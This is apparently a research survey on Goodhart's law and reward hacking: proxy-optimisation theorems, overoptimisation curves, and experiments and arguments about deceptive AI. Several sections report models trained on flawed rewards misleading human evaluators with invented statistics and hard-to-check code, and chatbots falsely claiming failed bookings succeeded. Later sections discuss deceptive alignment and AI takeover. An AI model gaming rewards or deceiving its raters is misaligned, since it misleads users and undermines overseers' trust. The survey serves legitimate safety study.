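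They also prove that, in a bounded, continuous world, a proxy can match people's values to within any tolerance on all but a tiny share of states and still have its maximum at the worst state. They construct one by adding a very thin spike at that state. They stress that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they think this one is unnatural. They still recommend designs that limit pressure, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options.

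### Proxies that nothing can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how a system optimised it. They work with *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation, and write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies for which

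J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that a change from π to π′ looks like progress and makes things worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. Suppose she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, increasing its reward can't leave her worse off, because each extra rewarded room makes up for a neglected kitchen. If she rewards it only for the attic, it will score better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which would be worth twice as much to her.

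Even the better proxy is hackable when policies can act randomly. A policy that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A policy that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time has a higher true value, 1.9, but scores only 0.9 on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two directions differ, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the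 proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still possible. But if the system has to choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

This theorem covers simple environments with finitely many situations and actions. It shows that a harmful change exists, but an optimiser may never make it. The definition is also so strict that a reward for washing dishes could count as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition closer to what people fear. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but maximising it gives less true reward than the base policy did.

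### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same geometry to explain why optimising a proxy often raises the true reward before lowering it. The action frequencies that policies can achieve form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. An optimiser starts inside and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser hits a face, it slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy score, and the true reward may then fall.

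Suppose the two rewards are 40° apart. Inside the solid, the true reward rises at cos 40°, or about 77%, of its fastest rate. Then the path meets a face and turns 60° from the proxy, on the side away from the true reward, which puts it at 100° to the true reward. The proxy score keeps rising at 50% of its fastest rate, while the true reward falls at about 17% of its fastest rate. If the path had turned 60° the other way, both rewards would have kept rising.

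Each turn widens the angle between the path and the proxy, so the proxy score rises more slowly. A wider angle also makes the path more likely to point away from the true reward. In this model, more pressure therefore makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common these falls are in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, though not necessarily below its starting level. Real proxies aren't random blends, so this figure doesn't estimate how often they fail.

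The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer doesn't know the true reward but knows that it is within an angle θ of the proxy. Once the path is more than 90° − θ from the proxy, the true reward might be falling. She can detect this because the proxy score then rises at less than sin θ times its fastest rate. For θ = 40° the limit is 64% of the fastest rate, so in the example she would stop at the face.

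In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops the optimiser even when the path has turned towards the true reward. If the developer underestimates θ, the rule may give no protection.

### How common extreme errors are

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a proxy score as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. Their results depend on the *tail* of the error, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, so that e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Errors that are not heavy-tailed, such as normally distributed ones, are *light-tailed*.

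Suppose a developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold t, and an answer's true value V and error X are independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value of the kept answers grows without limit as t rises, provided that V has no upper limit and extreme errors are rare enough. Errors are rare enough if, as t rises, an error above t + 1 becomes vanishingly rare compared with one above t, as happens with normally distributed errors.

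When large errors are extremely rare, an answer is unlikely to reach a very high score through error alone, so some of the score has to come from value. For the judge's honest answers, half of the score came from value, so answers that scored 30 would be worth 15 on average.

When errors are heavy-tailed and values are not, a huge score almost always comes from one huge error. It then reveals almost nothing about value, so the average true value of the selected answers returns to what it would be without selection:

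lim E[V | X + V ≥ t] = E[V] as t → ∞

Suppose V has a standard normal distribution and the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x³. For large thresholds, the average true value is then about 3/t. It is 0.1 when the threshold is 30 and 0.01 when the threshold is 300. (The proof needs slightly more than a heavy tail. The sum of two errors must be large mainly when one of them is.)

If errors are independent of true value, the average true value of the selected answers can't fall below E[V], however heavy the tails are. A more valuable answer needs a smaller error in its favour to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to be selected. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic", but in their model the developer loses the gains from moderate selection and ends up no worse off than if she had never selected.

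Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty that developers often use in reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, there is a policy that achieves it with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model. Such a policy gives ordinary answers nearly all the time and very occasionally gives a wildly overrated one.

If training raises the share of answers with errors above t to 10/t, it adds at least about 10 to the average error. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare such errors were before training.

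| Error threshold (t) | Share above it after training | KL if Pr(X > t) = 1/t² | KL if Pr(X > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the same increase in score requires less and less divergence from the base model as the policy relies on rarer and larger errors. With the exponential tail, the required divergence stays close to 10 nats. If true values are light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the base model gives answers that are about as valuable as the base model's.

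Limiting the reward model's maximum score would rule out such a policy. Even without a limit, training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still raise true value. They also prove that the penalty works as developers hope when errors and values are light-tailed and independent, and values have no upper limit. In that case, the best policy's true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

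### Scores from two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They gave both models 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or parts of words), and gave Starling another 16,000 texts written mostly by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, though consistent with a light tail.

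Because sampling can miss rare extremes, they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce the best string they found. If a model produced that string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its KL divergence from Llama would be about 13 nats, more than best-of-60,000 sampling would produce, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher than Llama's.

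This is mildly reassuring about these two models. But Kwa and colleagues could measure only the scores, since nobody knew the true values, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. They also think errors probably aren't independent of value in practice, so the theorem that guarantees ever-growing benefits may not apply to real reward models. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

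### When worse options have more extreme errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a similar model but asked how well scores and true values correlate among the top-scoring fraction α. If both the values and the errors are normal, then for very small α this correlation is roughly

1 / (ε × √(2 ln(1/α)))

where ε is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the values. The correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. True value keeps rising all the while, so a weak correlation among the best-scoring options doesn't mean that further selection has stopped helping.

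Another case combines exponential errors with true values between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it makes every option less likely to pass by the same factor. The mix of selected options stays the same, so further selection doesn't change their average true value.

If errors instead follow a power law, such as the 1/x³ tail, the correlation between score and true value can become negative among the top scorers, and harder selection then lowers true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to avoid selecting a fraction smaller than ε. If the overall correlation is 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. For normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the limit under their formula is about one in 50 billion.

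Selection can do worse than no selection only when errors depend on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but extreme errors are most common among the worst options. Hard selection favours the options most prone to extreme errors, so the average true value of the selected options can fall without limit.

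Suppose 99% of answers are worth 0 and have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are worth −20. Their errors also average zero with a standard deviation of about 1, but one in 2,500 of these answers is overrated by 50 and the rest are very slightly underrated. About four in a million of all answers are therefore worth −20 but score 30. Ordinary answers practically never score above 10, so a developer who sets the threshold at 10 gets only answers worth −20. The judge who was fooled once in a thousand answers had the same weakness.

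El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that heavy tails can arise when a system changes its surroundings. For example, a recommender that alters its users' tastes may produce outcomes its designers never see when they test it on a fixed dataset.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't know beforehand how much optimisation pressure is too much. The paper starts from two gaps between what developers want and what they get. The written objective is only a proxy, and training doesn't satisfy even that objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, datasets are finite and training stops before it finds the best solution.

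Maier and colleagues then discuss the work on tails, including *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which drops the assumption that errors and values are independent. In the cases these papers study, optimisation remains useful if true values have a heavier tail than errors, but it can become useless or harmful if errors have the heavier tail. Maier and colleagues point out that nobody can write down the true objective of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can calculate either tail. They conclude that harm is a plausible default under continued optimisation and that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise.

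They are right that ordinary testing can't establish what the tail looks like, because a sample can easily miss rare errors like the ones that fooled the judge. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues has a similar problem. To use it, the developer needs a limit on the angle between the proxy and a true reward she can't write down.

But an unknown tail isn't necessarily heavy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions. They expect heavy-tailed errors because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof. The gaps they describe also differ in their effects. For example, training that stops short of the best solution to a flawed objective may protect people from the flaw.

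Developers can sometimes learn enough to set a useful budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL divergence of K, no policy can improve on the base model by more than

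σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit on the right comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and provide no information about the rest. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about 2pM normal draws. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, optimising beyond about 13 nats can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that threshold by only 2.3 nats.

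Under this model, a developer could choose a budget by counting her comparisons. But the bound only marks where extra pressure can no longer help, and a real system could start to get worse much earlier. The model also assumes that each comparison reports the true reward with, at most, random noise, so it doesn't cover a judge who falls for the same trick every time.

Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity. This proposal has a related difficulty, because developers can't tell whether a particular margin is large enough if nobody can estimate the breaking point. The argument supports caution but doesn't establish how much pressure to allow.

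### Where the claim holds and where it fails

Pushing harder on an imperfect proxy does not always end up making results worse. If the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, selecting harder always raises the average true value. In about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never fell after its initial rise, although most of the proxies were imperfect.

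The theorems prove narrower claims. Optimising a proxy completely can be arbitrarily bad if the proxy omits something valuable that competes for the same resources and can fall far enough. Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can eventually cancel the gains from selection, even if those errors are independent of value. Strong selection can be worse than none if the most extreme errors occur among bad options.

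Even these results concern value, not danger. A very low value in the mathematics could represent a useless answer or a lethal one. To infer danger from lost value, we need a separate reason to think that the options a proxy overrates most are harmful. One reason is that a plan may mislead the people who judge it, which both makes the plan harmful and inflates its score.

The same reasoning applies to a tree of copies choosing among plans. Suppose some plans are more persuasive than they deserve to be, but the excess is unrelated to their merit. The most persuasive plan is then, on average, at least as good as one picked at random. It can be worse on average only if the most overrated plans tend to be bad. Wentworth's argument that persuasive ideas will reach the top doesn't establish that overrated plans tend to be bad. Christiano's attacks, which turn a copy against the group, would establish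 it if a search is likely to find them.

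## 2020 to 2026: what happens to quality as pressure rises

The theorems can't show which errors real proxies have, so researchers have had to measure what happens to quality as pressure rises. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did this with a language model that summarised Reddit posts.

They used RLHF. To find out how far they could optimise against a reward model, they trained a series of summarisers against an early version of theirs, some lightly and some heavily. People then compared the models' summaries with human-written summaries of the same posts.

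Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that they would be better. Eventually, the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of the over-optimised summarisers had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, which best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach.

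Optimisation produced much better summaries than imitation alone when it stopped before quality fell. People preferred a moderately optimised model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation. A better proxy could also be optimised harder before quality fell. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with their reward models.

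### An artificial judge and two fitted curves

Collecting enough human judgements to trace such a curve in detail would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons made by the gold model, then optimised answers for each proxy's score.

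They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. This is a natural scale for best-of-n because the highest of n normally distributed scores grows roughly in proportion to it. With the starting score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β makes the curve bend down sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it doesn't just fit the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, where it makes the score rise infinitely fast.

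For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd. The score peaks where this slope is zero, at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). The whole gain is lost by d = α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak and four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d. The peak lies at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and the gold score there is β times this distance. The gain has gone by d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far in d and 7.4 times as far in KL divergence.

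The coefficients in the following table are invented, but they show how sensitive the peak is to β.

| Method, with α = 1 | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL when the gain has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 25 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |

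For best-of-n, cutting β by a fifth moves the peak from about 150 samples to about 1,400.

Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores become unreliable. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in quality, because independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the rise.

### Larger reward models move the peak

In these experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew. Larger reward models therefore moved the peak outwards and raised it, but did not remove it from the fitted curves. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the reward models did little better than chance.

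β fell roughly logarithmically with size, and if that trend continued, it would reach zero at some finite size and the peak would disappear. We could infer little about human judgement from this, because the gold model was a reward model of the same type as the proxies, so a large enough proxy with enough data could presumably copy it exactly. People also make mistakes, which a reward model that copied their judgements perfectly would reproduce.

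When Gao and colleagues increased the size of the optimised model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. This was surprising, because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The result counts against a simple link between capability and over-optimisation, though it rests on only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

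Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the language model changes. If the coefficients stay the same each time and the distances add up, k rounds give

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

This moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple both. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction and expected it to fail when the rounds became too short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for doubt, arguing that as a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

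The main weakness of this evidence is that the judge, the gold model, is artificial. In one example, Gao and colleagues asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small proxy to choose among the answers. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its proxy score rose to 0.90 while its gold score fell to −0.34, the pattern expected from over-optimisation. But the best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. Single examples are noisy, and Gao and colleagues averaged over many questions, but the averages still measure agreement with a judge that makes mistakes like this one.

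### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use *direct alignment algorithms*, which train the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. This removes the separate model whose errors a search could exploit, but the problem may remain.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs when a model is trained directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured how often the language model GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and this rate followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. The training comparisons are a limited sample of what people prefer, so a model can fit them in ways that fail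 elsewhere.

The rise and fall in quality matters more than the exact formula. A quadratic curve in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, since models often learn that longer answers win. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. That would be expected if length is only one of many errors that training can exploit.

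### How much pressure a dataset can support

Under the theoretical bound from Aouad and colleagues, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can usefully draw about ten times as many samples. Drawing fewer may miss improvements, while drawing more risks over-optimisation.

Collecting more data helps only a little, because the best possible gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this theoretical maximum by about 37%, if every answer is relevant to every prompt.

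Aouad and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on different numbers of comparisons (M), drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n achieved. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while one based on M itself explained only 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to the square-root form to tell which was right for that proxy, but the square-root form fit the larger proxies clearly better. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

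These results support the predicted height of the peak more directly than its location. The largest search reached about 8 nats, while the theory would allow about 13 for 300,000 comparisons if every answer were relevant. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a model to produce new ones, and they used no human judgements. The results don't yet give developers a safe limit on optimisation for a chatbot that people rate.

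### A legal model that stopped answering

A smaller experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of true score. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right.

During training, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true score stayed close to zero. The true score gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

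These results are compatible because the model mostly stopped answering. Before training, it was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on about 40%, for an average score of 0.10. After training, it was right on 7.2% and wrong on 3.7%, for an average of about 0.04. The score changed little, so someone tracking only the score would have missed that the model had become almost useless.

The model may not have lost any legal knowledge. It was right on 66% of the questions it still answered, up from 56%, though that covers only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk capped each response at 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that cap. Responses grew until they reached it, which left no room for the verdict at the end. A longer limit might have restored many of the answers. The experiment shows that a deliberately crude proxy can cause this failure, but it provides little evidence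 of how often reward models trained on human preferences fail in this way.

### People approve more wrong answers

A reader can usually tell that a summary has got worse by comparing it with the original post, but other outputs are harder to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could make a model's mistakes more convincing to real people.

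In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

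For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually written a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
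|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised approval in all three cases but barely improved correctness. In the first case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators worked at least as hard when checking the trained models. In the reading task they used all three minutes with both models, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had changed. The original reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both options in turn, while the trained one invented statistics that fitted its answer and stuck to one side. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that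 was hard to read but passed the tests people tended to write. In one case, evaluators caught an error in a program that passed 58% of the full set of tests, but approved a replacement that passed only 27%.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that the harm came from optimising a flawed proxy, not from reinforcement learning itself.

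The experiment tested evaluators at only two levels of optimisation pressure, before and after training, so it does not show whether approval of wrong answers rose steadily, jumped at the start or peaked partway through. The evaluators also worked under tight time limits, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller for experts with more time or for current systems.

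Even with two levels, the result changes how to read the earlier curves. Stiennon and colleagues could see quality fall because their labellers noticed it. If Wen and colleagues had plotted human approval, they would have seen only improvement. A peak in human ratings shows that people can still detect a decline that the reward model's scores don't reflect. If the ratings never peak, that could mean either that the outputs are still getting better or that people are now misjudging them too.

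### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams and colleagues followed models through many rounds of training, which gave them more levels of pressure to compare, but they used other language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had trained to be safe. After each round, they trained the next version on that round's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, ticket bookings, risky decisions and politics.

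Training also increased this harmful behaviour in a second family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then tried to repair the proxy by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned a less obvious way to get good ratings, which was to talk users out of the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

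Mixing in standard safety examples did even less. In the conversations about personal problems, they hardly reduced harmful behaviour, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. But models trained with them scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Without them, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. These tests are proxies too, and a developer who relied on them could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

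The users were simulated, so the results can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. But Wen and colleagues found that a model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Real users' approval was also misleading for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but the problem became obvious within days of release. A false claim in a long argument may be harder to recognise than flattery, which is easy to spot when many people compare answers. We can't tell from this episode where quality peaks, because OpenAI released one version, not a series of models trained under increasing pressure.

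### Persuasion beyond expert level

Experienced human judges might be a reasonable defence if AI systems argued no better than people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

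The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In a follow-up study, the experts still lost after using a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, the coached experts could match it.

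These experiments compared AI systems with people, and didn't test whether more optimisation made the systems more persuasive. Persuasion also isn't the same as deception, since a person may change her mind because she has learned something true. The results matter here because they make human judgement look easier to exploit. A system trained to win approval may only need to produce more plausible arguments than a person has time to check, rather than discover some exotic message that overrides her judgement.

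These results also lend some support to limiting the length of messages between copies, which is one of the patches for trees of imitated humans. Making the AI's messages slower and shorter removed its lead over coached experts. But this only brought the AI down to the level of some of the most persuasive people the researchers could find, who can presumably talk others into mistakes too.

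## 2019 to 2026: language models as imitators under reward training

The language models in those experiments all learned to predict human text before being trained on ratings or rewards. This first stage, called *pre-training*, is a form of imitation, much like Christiano's copycat. If imitating people is safer than pursuing a score, some of that safety might survive reward training, depending on what pre-training produces and how much the later training changes it.

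### Two ways to predict a person

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text is harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply. A model that reads the product first must factorise it to predict the rest, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the primes are large enough. A perfect predictor would also have to predict mistakes that the writers themselves didn't foresee. The training task therefore doesn't stop a model from becoming smarter than the people it predicts, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if such a model thought the way they do.

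Christiano replied that he also expected these models to think in ways very unlike humans, and to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict a person or *by* predicting one. To find out how a news story will turn out, for example, we could have the model predict the outcome directly or predict a person reasoning about it step by step. If the second method works better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take.

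In the first case, the model imitates people by optimising, using methods of prediction it has found itself. In the second, it optimises because it imitates people who do. Planning copied from people should keep some human habits, such as stopping when the job is good enough. We have much less reason to expect those habits in the methods a model uses to predict people, even if its predictions look perfectly human.

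Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models approached the limit that Yudkowsky described. He compared text prediction to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games wouldn't be impressive. We therefore can't infer much about models that are far from perfect from how hard perfect prediction is.

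Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, added that a model with limited computing power has to use it where it reduces errors the most. The easiest way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to run the same process that causes them, and random mistakes aren't worth the effort. This favours Christiano's second case for models of moderate ability. The argument doesn't establish how capable a model can become before this changes, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement that would.

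### The case that imitators won't cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter first argue that a highly advanced imitator should be unlikely to take control of humanity and then let everyone die, because training pushes it to be indistinguishable from people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that did these things would be an obviously terrible imitation of a person. They think anyone who claims otherwise needs a careful argument, and that the six such arguments they examine all fail.

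Cohen and Hutter reconstruct David Krueger's argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* as a point about simplicity. "Achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "pursue this goal as a person would", so a model might learn the first from examples of the second. They reply that the two rules predict different behaviour. People who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper don't take over the world to make sure it turns out well, and a system clever enough to take over should be able to notice the difference.

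Christiano had suggested a stranger idea, which he considered only possibly correct. A predictor might come to assign high probability to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert a harmful output at an important moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that this hypothesis is needlessly complicated, because the beings would have to pick our world, and the right place in it, from all the worlds they might imitate. It is simpler to suppose that the data came directly from such a world.

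The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that infers it is in the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the plot. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe a fictional takeover but can't write a plan that would succeed in reality, so a faithful imitation of that author couldn't write one either.

### Hidden goals inside an imitator

Other arguments concern a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained model (or part of one) that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Training only for accurate imitation might still produce one.

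In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed one way a system that makes predictions could become dangerous. Good prediction sometimes requires the system to choose what to think about. Those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources. The part of the system that makes the choices might therefore try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this part can act on such a plan only if it believes its choices affect the outside world. They compare the belief that its choices matter only through their effect on the calculation that leads to the next prediction with the belief that they also change the state of a computer on Earth, which can affect nearby people and machines. Both beliefs fit its experience, because none of its choices has ever had a visible effect outside the calculation before the calculation ended.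 Cohen and Hutter expect it to adopt the first belief because it is simpler.

One objection is that a system that predicts people well must already know a lot about Earth, including the computers there. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but say that knowing what a computer actually does isn't enough. To compare options, an agent must also work out what would happen if it chose an option it won't choose. A belief about effects on Earth needs an extra rule for inserting those hypothetical choices, and nothing in the system's experience supports such a rule.

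This reply is good for a model that only makes predictions, but much weaker for one that developers later reward for running programs, reading the results and completing long tasks. Such a model repeatedly sees the effects its choices have outside its own calculations, and those effects determine its reward.

The argument from *deceptive alignment* also starts with a goal-directed part, or subagent, inside the model. The subagent understands that it is in training and that poor imitation would lead the training algorithm to change it. So it imitates people well for now, planning to pursue its own goal after deployment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger's group claimed only that it might happen, and that the group's examples involved reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

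Cohen and Hutter first object to the beliefs the story requires. A subagent that emerges because it improves the next prediction doesn't need to believe it will still exist after the next training step, or even to have a view about which part of the world it is.

Cohen and Hutter also object that the subagent couldn't protect itself. To imitate a person well, the model must contain some part that works out what the person would do. During training, the subagent only ever approves that part's answer. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler, or reuse its parameters for a task that improves the predictions. Always approving also leaves the subagent with no way to control how each training step changes it.

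They say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and becomes more complicated if both parts share parameters. But they argue that training would still erode any function that no longer affected the output, much as a network that recognises both pictures and music would lose its skill with music if it trained only on pictures. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about training rather than an observed result.

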